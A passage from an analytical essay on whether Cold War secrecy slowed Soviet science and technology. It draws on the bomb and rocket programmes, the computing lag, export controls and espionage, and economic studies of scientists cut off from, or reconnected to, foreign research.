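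Korolev depended on engines, guidance systems and radios from organisations in several ministries. He brought their chief designers together in an informal council, where they could settle problems directly instead of writing through ministries and first departments. The authorities kept his name secret from the public until he died in 1966, but the people who built his rockets knew whom to call. Secrecy was strict towards outsiders and much looser among colleagues, which is probably the best arrangement for a team with a clear goal.

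The Soviet programme to land people on the Moon failed. The leadership committed to a landing only in 1964, three years after the Americans, and divided money among rival designers. All four launches of the giant N1 rocket failed. The engineers worked under much the same secrecy as the builders of Sputnik, so secrecy alone cannot explain why one programme succeeded and the other failed.

### Why Soviet weapons were simple

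Most secret weapons work was far more ordinary than the bomb. Alexander found that Soviet weapons tended to be simple, to reuse existing parts, and to improve in small steps. American specialists who took apart an SA-6 anti-aircraft missile called its engine "unbelievably simple but effective". The engine needed no pumps, sensors or fuel control system, though it lost efficiency away from the speed and height it was designed for. The missile shared parts with other Soviet missiles that had entered service over more than ten years.

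Alexander explains this mainly by the planned economy. Designers could not count on new suppliers to deliver, so using parts that factories already made was safer. Handbooks restricted the choice of materials and methods. The Ministry of Defence, unlike most Soviet customers, could insist that design bureaus deliver what they had promised, which discouraged them from promising anything risky. All of this would have applied to unclassified weapons too. One exception was the T-64 tank of the late 1960s, which had a new engine, gun, suspension and automatic loader.

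Secrecy also kept some of the best scientists away from classified work, because those who did it could rarely travel abroad and found it hard to publish. Several scientists told Alexander or his colleagues that weak researchers could hide inferior work in military laboratories, where few people would examine it. Not all of his sources agreed, but he thought the complaint too common to ignore. At Arzamas-16 in the 1940s, by contrast, Beria had collected many of the country's best physicists, who knew they might lose their freedom if a test failed. Mediocre work could continue more easily in secret laboratories without such people or such pressure.

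Civilian scientists who helped the military often solved problems without knowing their purpose and sent the answers to a post-box number. This could work well for a clearly defined calculation, but not when the right answer depended on how it would be used.

Soviet engineers also told Alexander that orders to copy Western devices set back their own research by nearly as many years as the copying took. Stalin had made the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev copy the American B-29 bomber, and electronics engineers made the same complaint decades later. Alexander notes that the complaint may be self-serving. Still, drawings seldom include the practical skill needed to build a device, and people usually pass on that skill in person. Alexander reports that Soviet writers envied Western scientists, who could telephone or visit others in their field, and he blames both secrecy and the barriers between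 institutions for the difference.

Soviet officials who could not judge secret research often relied on what foreigners were doing, and the greater openness of the United States made up for some of their own secrecy. At the atomic test of 1949, Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion whether this one looked the same. He acted on the hydrogen bomb only after Truman announced the American programme. Decades later the physicist Leonid Rudakov said his fusion work got full funding after an American article on beam weapons mentioned him by name.

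### A programme that had to be secret

The Soviet Union also built the largest biological weapons programme in history, after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

The biological weapons programme started from a weak position because the party had suppressed genetics until the mid-1960s. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade the leadership to fund modern biology by arguing that it had military uses. Military funding revived biology in the 1970s, much as the bomb project had protected physics. But the biologists could not publish their secret work, and many researchers knew little of its purpose.

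Secrecy also hid dangers from people who needed to know. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, so doctors treated the victims without knowing the source of the disease. It is hard to tell from the biological weapons programme how secrecy affected the speed of research, because such work was illegal and no open programme could have existed for comparison.

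### Secrecy or priority?

The Soviet atomic project was secret both before and after Hiroshima, and Kurchatov led its research throughout. It was small and slow until August 1945, then got first claim on the whole economy and tested a bomb four years later. It also benefited from the end of the war, which freed people and factories, and from the American success, which proved that a bomb would work. Secrecy barely changed, so it cannot explain the acceleration.

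Priority did not guarantee success. Alexander cites the Tu-144, the Soviet supersonic airliner, which had abundant resources and political backing but never overcame its technical problems. Orders from the top could also prolong a mistake. In November 1953 the government ordered work on a much larger Layer Cake that Sakharov had promised too hastily. The theorists had the information they needed and soon saw that the design had little future, but they lacked the power to stop, and the decree kept some of them working on it until July 1955.

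It is harder to show that the bomb needed secrecy. The Americans were ahead, so they had little to learn from Soviet physics. But they did try to keep uranium from the Soviets, removing about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from the future Soviet zone of Germany, and would have gained from knowing how short of it the Soviets were. Stalin also had political reasons to conceal how few bombs he had. Hiding ore supplies and stockpiles therefore had real advantages, but it did not require withholding a reaction rate from Tamm.

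Kurchatov later favoured more openness where weapons were not involved. In April 1956 he lectured in Britain on Soviet attempts to produce energy from controlled fusion, a subject the Western powers still classified. Alexander writes that the United States declassified its fusion research in 1958, after scientists from India, Britain and the Soviet Union had revealed theirs.

The bomb and the rockets show that a government can keep research secret and still succeed quickly if it gathers excellent people, lets them talk to one another and gives them whatever they ask for. The losses that Goncharov documents were small compared with the delays caused by uranium, reactors and Beria's attention. But only a few projects can have first claim on resources. The BESM's designers waited for storage tubes because another machine had priority, and thousands of post-box institutes had the same secrecy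 rules as Arzamas-16 but no one like Beria to waive them.

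## Comparisons between fields and countries: did secrecy cause the computing lag?

Edward Teller, who helped invent the American hydrogen bomb, argued for decades that the United States would stay further ahead of the Soviet Union if it kept fewer secrets. The argument linked to his name compares nuclear weapons with computing. The United States kept its nuclear weapons research secret, and the Soviet Union soon matched it. American computing was much more open, and the United States stayed ahead in that field.

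### Teller's case for openness

The Harvard Crimson's *Teller Asks Release Of Secrets by U.S* reports that in 1963 Teller told a student audience that the United States should "unilaterally abandon secrecy" about technical matters, though not about where it deployed its weapons. Teller (1973) repeated the call in *Kicking the Secrecy Habit* and guessed that the Russians already knew most American secrets.

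Teller co-wrote the report that comes closest to making the usual comparison with computing. He was one of nine members of a task force on secrecy set up by the Defense Science Board (1970), which advised the US Defense Department. In their report of 1 July 1970, the members wrote that the Soviet Union "very rapidly gained knowledge of our wartime work on nuclear weapons". They later wrote that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing "was uniformly and greatly raised after the decision in 1946" to publish wartime findings. They did not compare the two cases directly, and they gave no figures for either.

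Teller drew a similar contrast under his own name in *The Secrecy Charade*, published in Reason in 1982. He called American secrecy "useless" in military areas where he thought the Soviets were probably ahead. In high-technology industries, he wrote, the United States led, but "efforts to conceal our progress slow us down". Teller did not mention computing, but in 2014 the historian George Dyson, in *Secrecy versus Openness*, named digital computing as a field where the United States had chosen openness and Teller's opinion "appears to have been correct".

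Teller had worked within the secrecy system and deeply distrusted the Soviet Union, so his support for openness carries some weight. But he also wanted the public to back new defensive weapons, and he complained that secrecy stopped him from explaining them.

### Testing the comparison

| | Nuclear weapons | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Secret | Much more open after 1946 |
| Soviet policy | Secret | Secret, though textbooks appeared from 1956 |
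| Result | The Soviet Union caught up within a few years | The United States stayed ahead |

Only the American policy differs much between the two columns. If the comparison is sound, it shows that American openness helped the United States, or that American secrecy failed to hold the Soviets back. It can't show that Soviet secrecy slowed Soviet research, because the Soviet Union was secretive in both fields and did well in one of them. The Soviet Union was also more secretive about the bomb than about computers, the opposite of what we would expect if secrecy had caused the computing lag.

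The fields also differ in what it takes to catch up. A country that has tested a bomb has largely caught up, and a few dozen bombs are already a serious threat. Computing requires thousands of good machines, and a rival will have a better model in a few years. The Soviet leadership also gave the bomb first claim on resources across the economy, which it never did for computers.

The claim about 1946 is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist's handbook for officials who classify nuclear research, repeats it, citing only the task force. According to the National Academies, the published results of wartime radar research also enormously benefited universities and industry abroad, including in the Soviet Union. The American lead could therefore have grown only if American firms gained more from the same publications. They may well have,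 since they had better factories and more customers, but in that case the lead came from those advantages as well as from openness.

Teller also exaggerated when he called secrecy useless. The Soviets tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb three years after the Americans, partly because they had kept studying a design that secret American calculations had already ruled out. The task force, more careful than Teller, thought that tightly controlled information might stay secret for about five years on average, but that the government should not count on more than one year for anything vital. It also noted that neither Britain nor China took long to develop hydrogen weapons, despite the secrecy of both superpowers.

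The task force proposed classifying perhaps 90 per cent less technical information. It wanted research and early development to be open, and secrecy to begin when a project approached the blueprint stage. A rival needs detailed drawings and manufacturing methods to build a device, and these are harder to rediscover than a principle. This distinction may explain much of the contrast between the two fields. American openness about computers gave away less than it seemed to, because Soviet engineers could read about American machines in translation within a couple of years but could not learn from a journal how to make millions of reliable parts.

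Teller's account of Soviet science also complicates his case. In *Reason* he wrote that secrecy hurt the Soviet Union because junior scientists contributed less and less intelligently. But he also believed that the Soviets probably knew military secrets that Americans would discover only in the next three years. He reconciled these views by arguing that secrecy harms an open society more. Many of the best American scientists refused secret work, he wrote in 1973, while prestige and money drew Soviet scientists into it. A member of the task force attributed a similar view to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who thought secrecy was an effective tool in a closed society but a much weaker one in an open society. If Bohr and Teller were right, the Soviet record would understate the harm secrecy does to a democracy.

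### Poor components

A computer needs thousands of parts that seldom fail. Lebedev's first machine, the MESM, had about 6,000 vacuum tubes. If each tube lasted 2,000 hours on average, one would fail about every 20 minutes, and an hour-long calculation would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. If the tubes lasted 10,000 hours, one would fail about every 100 minutes, and the chance would rise to about 55 per cent. These lifetimes are invented, but they show how moderately unreliable parts can severely limit a well-designed machine.

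Soviet factories had trouble with parts throughout the period. Bruk's laboratory ran out of good tubes around 1950. Twenty-five years later, three ministries jointly asked the intelligence services for the memory of an American cruise-missile computer. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), Soviet designers had a history of reliability problems with such computers, and the request got the highest priority.

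Secrecy probably made this somewhat worse, since an engineer who could not say what a part was for had more trouble getting the right one. But nobody has shown that Soviet tubes or chips failed because someone withheld a report. For the missile memory, three ministries were able to agree on what they all lacked.

### Planning targets

Soviet managers often lost out by introducing something new. Suppose a factory has to make 100 computers a year and its managers get a bonus only if they meet the target. Switching to a better model stops production for three months, so the factory makes 75 and the managers lose their bonus. They are better off keeping the old model, even if they know all about the new one and think it is better.

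In *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), Thane Gustafson examined twelve years of Soviet attempts to fix such problems. The government let a state committee plan important projects from research to production, and put some research institutes and factories under one management. It also spent more on pilot plants, where engineers try out a process before full production. Gustafson found that these reforms had not removed the obstacles, which lay deep in the political and economic structure.

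This explanation hardly depends on secrecy, and it also applies to industries that had few secrets. Ronald Amann, a specialist on Soviet technology, noted that plastics and man-made fibres replaced steel and cotton much more slowly in the Soviet Union than elsewhere. A country that is slow to adopt plastics will probably be slow to adopt computers too, with or without censorship.

The two problems overlapped. Parrott noted that pressure to perform encouraged subordinates to falsify what they told the leadership about their capacity. This resembled departmental secrecy, but the targets were their main reason for doing it.

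### Few civilian customers

Early Soviet computers went mainly to weapons researchers, and a small market makes each machine expensive. If a new design costs 10 million rubles to develop and each computer costs another 1 million to build, the average cost would be about 2.4 million per computer for seven machines, the number of Strelas built, and 1.1 million for a hundred. A larger market also brings in more users who find faults and write programs, which makes the next model better.

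Among the rival explanations, weak demand is the problem that secrecy most clearly made worse, because until the mid-1950s the government hid its computers from possible customers. But demand stayed weak after that policy ended. Diana Cappiello writes in *Minding the Gap* (2010) that Soviet planners profoundly misunderstood the value of computers in the 1960s and that industrial managers mistrusted them. By then Soviet readers could buy books about computers. Managers who reported false figures had good reason to dislike a machine that might expose them, and private firms competing for customers would have had more reason to buy one.

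### The campaign against cybernetics

In the early 1950s Soviet newspapers and journals attacked cybernetics as a false science. The campaign made some books hard to get and probably put off some students. But it was ideological censorship, so any harm it did is weak evidence about the effects of classification.

The timing makes it unlikely that the campaign against cybernetics had a large effect on the machines. Lebedev and his rivals finished the MESM, the Strela and the BESM during the campaign, and the gap in computing grew after cybernetics had become respectable by the early 1960s. Military secrecy may even have protected the designers, since ideologists had little chance to attack machines they were not allowed to know about.

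### Export controls

From the late 1940s, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries and coordinated the restrictions through a committee called COCOM. Computers were among the most tightly controlled goods. Cappiello argues that the controls and the Soviet response to them widened the gap in computing far more than either side expected.

Cappiello's main evidence is the sequence of events in 1967. The United States, under pressure from Western Europe, began to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. Within months the Soviet government passed resolution 1180/420, which made importing computers part of its plan for the industry. Cappiello concludes that the Soviet government gave up its own research just when it had a chance to buy foreign technology, and so made itself dependent on its adversaries.

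The sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the American change caused the Soviet one. Soviet leaders already knew they were falling behind, and they had their own reasons for choosing IBM's architecture. Cappiello also overstates how completely the Soviet Union abandoned its own designs, since it made one of them, the BESM-6, until 1987. She quotes Mikhail Sulim, the former deputy minister, as saying that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." But Sulim had left the project because he lost the argument over IBM. If Cappiello is right about 1967, the harm came when the controls were loosened, because the government turned away from its own machines for the chance to buy foreign ones.

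Gustafson thought the controls mattered much less. He wrote that the obstacles inside the Soviet Union "dwarf those of the most stringent embargo". In 1979 the Soviet Union bought $183 million of high technology from the United States, about a tenth of what it spent on advanced machinery from West Germany, France and Japan together. An American ban alone could not have done much while other countries were so willing to sell. But these totals cover all kinds of machinery, and the allies restricted computers more than most goods, so the controls probably mattered more in computing than Gustafson's figures suggest.

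He also saw a clear case for controls in industries where Soviet skills were already high, such as weapons, because engineers there learned a great deal from foreign equipment. In weaker industries, factories imported modern machines without getting better at designing their own. Withholding technology therefore hurts a capable rival more than a weak one. Soviet computing was a mix of the two, with very able designers but poor factories.

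The West imposed the controls independently of Soviet secrecy, but each could make the other's effects worse. Engineers who cannot buy a foreign part have to rely more on other engineers at home, so it matters more if those engineers are not allowed to tell them anything.

### Copied technology

A country that copies computers will always be somewhat behind, however good its engineers are. If it takes one year to obtain an American computer and four years to reproduce it, the copy appears five years after the original. Copying may still be sensible, since a country whose own designs would have been eight years behind gains three years. But its designers may lose practice and become unable to design a computer without an original to copy.

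By 1985, the Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that the Soviet Union depended on the West for innovation, though it could keep most of its military technology adequate by itself. Soviet rules required officials to compare every major project, military or civilian, with the best Western technology before approving it. A designer with an original idea would have had nothing foreign to compare it with, which must have made approval harder.

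Secrecy probably encouraged copying. The Soviet engineer who complained in 1955 that he knew more about foreign than domestic research had good reason to start from a foreign design. But the government copied IBM's architecture mainly to use its software, and it would have wanted that software even if all Soviet institutes had shared their results.

### Buying and stealing from the West

The Office of the Secretary of Defense described two Soviet programmes for acquiring Western technology. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) managed one, which sought single examples of equipment, blueprints and documents for designers to study. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran the other, which bought manufacturing equipment in quantity for production lines, often illegally through middlemen. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s the Soviets acquired more than 2,500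 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics.

Under the VPK's programme, a weapons design bureau asked for something it needed, such as documents on the IBM 370 computer. The VPK put the request on a list with a priority and often a sum of money, and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence or another agency. The State Committee for Science and Technology processed what the agencies obtained. Each year the ministries evaluated what they had received and estimated how many rubles it had saved them.

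| The VPK's programme in a typical year | |
|---|---|
| Money available, late 1970s | About 500 million rubles, or $1.4 billion |
| Requests, early 1980s | More than 3,500, of which agencies met about a third |
| Equipment acquired | 6,000 to 10,000 pieces, about half of them used in military research |
| Documents acquired | About 100,000, about a fifth of them used in military research |
| Military research projects that benefited, early 1980s | More than 5,000 |

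One of the acquisitions was an American machine for testing memory chips. Soviet engineers copied its design and saved several hundred person-years of work.

These figures need some caution. The Pentagon published them to win support for stricter protection of Western technology, and many apparently come from Soviet evaluations, whose authors wanted to show that the money was well spent. A project could also count as having "benefited" from a single useful article. But the programme was clearly large, and its scale fits what Soviet engineers said about their reliance on foreign models.

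The programme gives some support to both Teller and his opponents. About 76 per cent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials judged most significant had probably been under some kind of Western control, so restrictions often failed, as Teller said they would. But the agencies met only about a third of the requests each year, and the half-billion rubles set aside for them could not be spent on anything else. Restrictions evidently made some things harder and more expensive to get.

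A secretive country can thus draw on an open one and give little back. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner worried about this after a 1955 conference on atomic energy, where American and Soviet scientists had exchanged results. They wrote that if the other side learned everything the Americans knew while the Americans remained ignorant of its discoveries, "we will find it very hard to stay ahead in the game." Fifteen years later Seitz chaired the task force that recommended far less secrecy, so he seems to have decided the risk was worth taking.

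The Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that Soviet efforts had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, particularly microelectronics. Soviet secrecy may have done more harm than the size of the lag suggests, because Western technology made up for part of that harm. A secretive country without an open rival to learn from would not have had this help.

### Szilard against Groves

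The United States also used compartmentalization when it built the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, complained that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had insisted on the policy and defended it.

Szilard objected to secrecy between colleagues working on the same weapon, not to secrecy towards foreign governments. Jeremy Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that when Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, he immediately applied for a secret patent.

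Groves agreed with Szilard that compartmentalization hindered scientists' work but, unlike Szilard, thought the protection was worth it. In February 1946 he told a Senate committee that the more a scientist knows in his own and related fields, "the better job he can do", but that in atomic energy "the military security overrides that". Quist, who quotes this testimony, also cites a 1946 report on wartime research that was closer to Szilard's view. It concluded that enemy scientists had often discovered closely guarded techniques independently, and that American secrecy "merely slowed down our own production".

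A loss of information does not always delay the finished product. Suppose that designing a bomb takes 20 months and producing the explosive material, which happens at the same time, takes 30. If secrecy delayed the design by six months, the bomb would still be ready on time, but a three-month delay in production would make it three months late. Tamm's group in the Soviet Union waited ten months for a measurement that its colleagues already had, but this probably did not delay the hydrogen bomb. Szilard worked on reactors, which produced plutonium for the bomb, so the delays he saw could have mattered more. But measuring the effect would require knowing how fast the same people would have worked without Groves's rules.

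The project also did not apply those rules equally everywhere. At Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, the colour of a person's badge determined what they were allowed to know. Holders of white badges, who could see restricted data if they needed it, also attended a weekly colloquium that the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had introduced. Quist points out that the project employed most of the world's leading experts on the subject, so information still reached the people who could use it best. The Soviet bomb project later succeeded in much the same way.

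Bernstein saw a milder failure at Los Alamos in 1957, when he and another young physicist took summer jobs there. Nobody told them anything, not even what they were supposed to do, so they worked on a physics problem of their own. The laboratory lost a few weeks of two beginners' time, but a disorganised employer might have lost as much without any secrecy.

### What the comparisons can identify

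In October 1978 the director of the CIA invited specialists to dinner to discuss why the Soviet Union lagged in nearly all areas of science and technology despite spending so much on them. The invitation, in the CIA's *DCI Discussion/Dinner on Soviet Science and Technology Lags* (1978), noted that the Soviets did relatively better in military than in civilian technology. Military technology was the more secret of the two, so it should have done worse if secrecy had been the main cause of the lag.

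Comparing military and civilian laboratories can show only the combined effect of secrecy and priority, because the military sector also got the best people and materials. If, for example, military laboratories produced 20 per cent more than civilian ones with the same number of staff, priority may have added 30 percentage points and secrecy taken away 10, or priority may have added 60 and secrecy taken away 40. The comparison suggests that priority outweighed secrecy, but the loss from secrecy could still have been large.

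Research on controlled fusion looks like a better test because the Soviet Union helped to open the field, but Soviet researchers had already built a lead in secret. Bernstein recalls that when the main powers presented their secret fusion work at a conference in Geneva in 1958, the Russians had more to teach the Americans than to learn from them. Soviet fusion research was still successful in 1973, when Teller used the field as an example and the most promising kind of reactor was the tokamak, a Soviet invention. Openness may have helped after 1958, but we would need a measure of Soviet progress before and after that year to know.

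The timing of the lag counts against secrecy as the main cause, unless secrecy's effects took a long time to appear. The best Soviet computers came closest to American ones in the mid-1950s, soon after the years of harshest secrecy. By 1967 the gap was growing, even though Soviet engineers could by then read much more about computers. Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor who favoured openness, gave a reason why the effects might be delayed: secrecy could work for a short time in an organisation created for an emergency, before people learned to use it to protect their mistakes and advance their careers. That would fit the early success of the bomb and the BESM, and the later decline. But a planned economy may also find it easier to build one excellent machine than to supply a whole country with good ones, which would produce the same pattern.

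These comparisons show that heavy secrecy is not enough by itself to keep a country behind, because the Soviet Union kept up in several secret fields. They also make it unlikely that secrecy was the main cause of the computing lag, since Soviet industry lagged in plastics too. We cannot use them to estimate how many years of the lag secrecy caused. That would require following one field in one country while access to its results changed and its money, people and factories stayed much the same.

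## Statistical studies of blocked and reopened knowledge

Wars and revolutions sometimes change scientists' access to research within months, while most of them stay in the same jobs. Economists have used such changes to estimate the value of access to other people's research. Different studies measure what isolated scientists lose, what outsiders miss when a country does not share its research, and what a country gains by stealing from a rival.

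### How a sudden change helps

Scientists who cite the most important new research tend to write more influential articles, but this doesn't prove that reading the research helped them. In an article for LSE, the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger give the example of the physicists who advanced quantum theory in the 1920s and 1930s. These physicists were very productive and mostly cited one another, and they might have written important articles whatever they read.

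Studying a sudden change that the scientists did not choose avoids much of this problem. Suppose a war stops foreign journals from reaching a country. Its chemists, who relied on those journals, go from 10 papers a year to 6. Its botanists, who mostly read work from their own country, go from 10 to 9. If the war's other effects reduced each group's output by about one paper a year, the missing journals account for the other three papers the chemists lost.

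The calculation depends on a good comparison group. If the army had drafted the chemists' assistants but not the botanists', the economist would wrongly attribute the army's effect to the journals. Economists therefore check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the change, and whether the result stays similar when they choose the groups differently.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

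Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger applied this method to the First World War in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). The war split most of the scientific world between the Allies and the German-led Central Powers. After it ended, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of at least about half of international conferences until 1926.

Harvard's librarians stamped journals with their arrival dates, which show how much the First World War delayed deliveries. A German chemistry journal that used to arrive 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 27 days during the war, up from 10.

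Iaria and colleagues followed the publications of 8,734 university scientists in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on top research from the enemy camp with those that had relied on top research from home. American biochemists depended heavily on Germany, which led the world in their subject. Before the war, 32 per cent of their citations to top research went to the future enemy camp, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, and the estimates imply that their output fell by 55 per cent relative to a field that used only top research from home.

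Citations to recent enemy research fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations to research from home, while citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall. Ignorance of the recent work explains this better than hostility does. Scientists who read enemy papers but refused to cite them out of hostility would probably also have stopped citing German work printed before August 1914.

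Other effects of the war are harder to rule out. The result held after adjustments for war deaths and for anything that affected a whole field within one camp in a given year. It also held when Iaria and colleagues left out the chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. Secret war work in other fields could still explain some of the missing papers, because people who do such work publish less. But the gap lasted until 1930, long after most of that work had ended. Its persistence is also a little puzzling, since by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war. Perhaps a field that loses ten years does not easily recover, or something besides the journals was holding these scientists back.

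The study also has a statistical weakness. The war interrupted contact with allied countries less, so scientists who had relied on top research from those countries should have suffered much less. Their output seems to have fallen about half as much, but in the main comparison a difference that large would occur by chance about 14 times in 100. With a broader definition of top research and the strictest adjustments, that probability was below 1 in 100.

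The harm was very uneven. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of research harmed scientists about twice as much as losing access to the top 3 per cent. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half. If secret research works in the same way, it matters most whether a few excellent results reach a few excellent scientists, as they mostly did in the Soviet bomb project.

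Isolation also made research more varied. Iaria and colleagues used software to compare paper titles and found that after 1914, papers became about half a standard deviation less similar to those from the enemy camp, relative to papers from home. This somewhat supports the theory that isolated teams try different approaches. Title similarity doesn't measure how often the two camps repeated each other's work, because two papers can solve the same problem under quite different titles.

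These losses fell on the isolated side, so the figure of a third can't be applied to Soviet scientists without qualification. They did face a similar delay. Their copies of foreign journals came about six months late, not much worse than Harvard's wait of roughly 150 days for the German chemistry journal in 1919. But a government that classifies its own research can still buy foreign journals. It loses foreign knowledge only if it also restricts its scientists' reading and travel, as the Soviet government did, or if other countries retaliate. The fall in output is therefore a much stronger argument against isolating scientists than against classifying what they discover.

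### Translated books

In a study published in 2014, the economists Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin examined the opposite change, the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, using book translations to measure how ideas moved between countries. According to a summary by Iaria and colleagues, translations from Western languages into those of communist countries were rare during the Cold War and increased substantially afterwards. An earlier version of the study found that extremely few of the Eastern bloc's books on hard science had been translated into English.

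This evidence covers both scientists in the isolated country and those outside it, but it measures how much became available rather than how much research improved. A Russian physicist may have read a book in English years before the translation appeared, or may never have opened the translation. Publishers also became free to print whatever would sell, so part of the increase would have happened even if the Soviet government had never censored physics.

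### Soviet mathematics reaches the West

Around 1990, Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, asked a Soviet visitor about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer. The visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

Mathematics suits this kind of study because Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the barriers fell, American mathematicians in some subjects therefore faced many new results and competitors, while those in other subjects were little affected.

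Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely their earlier work overlapped with Soviet work. Those with the most overlap published less after 1992, although they might have been expected to gain the most from the new ideas. A mathematician whose subjects matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would have lost about 2.2 papers by 2008. The average American published 6.8 in that period, so this is the often-quoted loss of a third. But few mathematicians came close to a perfect match. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ten most prolific Americans ranged from about 0 to 0.6. Someone at 0.3 would have lost about 0.7 papers, or 10 per cent.

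The loss came mainly from competition. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, and they were much more productive than the average American mathematician. University jobs and journal pages were limited. The immigrants' papers roughly replaced the ones that Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence of a large increase in the total. A count of papers can thus miss a gain in knowledge, since a journal that prints 100 articles a year before and after the opening may print much better ones afterward.

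Citations are better evidence of what outsiders had been missing. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Papers written before the collapse were also cited more, with a share of citations about 40 per cent above the earlier trend.

But classification cannot have hidden those older papers, because they were already in print. American societies and publishers had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but Americans often didn't read them. In January 1962 NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the belt in 1959, and English translations of Soviet journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961. The end of the Soviet Union made it possible to telephone or visit a Soviet mathematician, and this seems to have mattered as much as getting the paper. The secrecy rules had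 restricted such contact, so they are partly to blame, along with the language barrier and American inattention.

Soviet mathematicians published far less than Americans on computer science, which Borjas and Doran attribute to limited funding for subjects that needed equipment. Lawrence Shepp, an American mathematician who knew Soviet colleagues from 1964, told them that people avoided statistics for a different reason, which was that working with sensitive data was politically dangerous. If he was right, secrecy can weaken a field by keeping people from entering it, and that loss would not appear in a comparison of researchers already working there.

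### Larger teams

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, used the same event to ask whether new knowledge makes mathematicians work in larger teams. When there is more to learn, each person can master a smaller share of it and needs colleagues more. An earlier version, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), compared the three subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet work had been strongest with the three where it had been weakest, excluding all papers with a Soviet author.

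| Average authors per paper | 1970–1990 | After 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields where Soviet work was strongest | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Subfields where Soviet work was weakest | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew across mathematics, but they grew about 8 per cent more in subfields where Soviet mathematics had been strong (1.33 ÷ 1.23 = 1.08). Authors in those subfields also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised.

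Competition for jobs could also have pushed mathematicians to work together. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at Japanese journals, because few if any Soviet mathematicians had moved to Japan, and found the same pattern. This is good evidence that knowledge was spreading, as well as people. However, the effect became statistically clear only about eight years after the opening, and it was no longer statistically significant when they ranked all 33 subfields instead of comparing groups.

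Both studies of mathematicians show that outsiders had been missing considerable knowledge. But larger teams do not necessarily mean faster research, and neither study measures how many months the West lost. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, a later paper by Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, uses the Soviet collapse to study whether specialists or generalists do more creative work, a question even less related to the harm secrecy did.

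### The mathematicians who had been isolated

Borjas and Doran focused on American mathematicians but also counted papers by Soviet ones. Dividing their averages by the number of years shows roughly how Soviet mathematicians' yearly output changed when their isolation ended.

| Papers per person per year | 1978–1991 | 1992–2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 0.48 | 0.40 | −16% |
| Soviets who stayed | 0.58 | 0.45 | −23% |
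| Soviets who moved to the United States | 1.27 | 1.60 | +26% |
| Soviets who moved elsewhere | 1.04 | 1.69 | +62% |

Everyone in the table had published by 1989, so many retired during the second period, which helps explain why the American figure fell. The mathematicians who stayed could now publish abroad and write to anyone they liked, but Russian science ran out of money at the same time, and their output fell slightly more than the Americans' did.

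The emigrants had both openness and well-funded universities, and they published more. But Borjas and Doran could identify an emigrant only from an address on a paper published after 1992, so the figures omit anyone who left and then gave up mathematics. The best and most energetic people were also the most likely to find jobs abroad. For both reasons, the true effect of moving was probably smaller than the table suggests. There is also no way to separate the effect of freedom from that of a salary.

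### What East Germany gained by spying

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measured what a country can gain by taking a rival's knowledge, using a database from the Stasi, the East German security ministry. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information that the foreign intelligence service received between 1970 and 1989, with dates and the informants' code names, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

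They matched this information to industries and found that the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in the industries that received more of it. Productivity here means the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been ...* (2022) puts the effect at 7.3 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information.

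Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry was half as productive as West German industry, it would have been only about 43 per cent as productive without espionage. That is a large effect for a spy service, though most of the gap remained.

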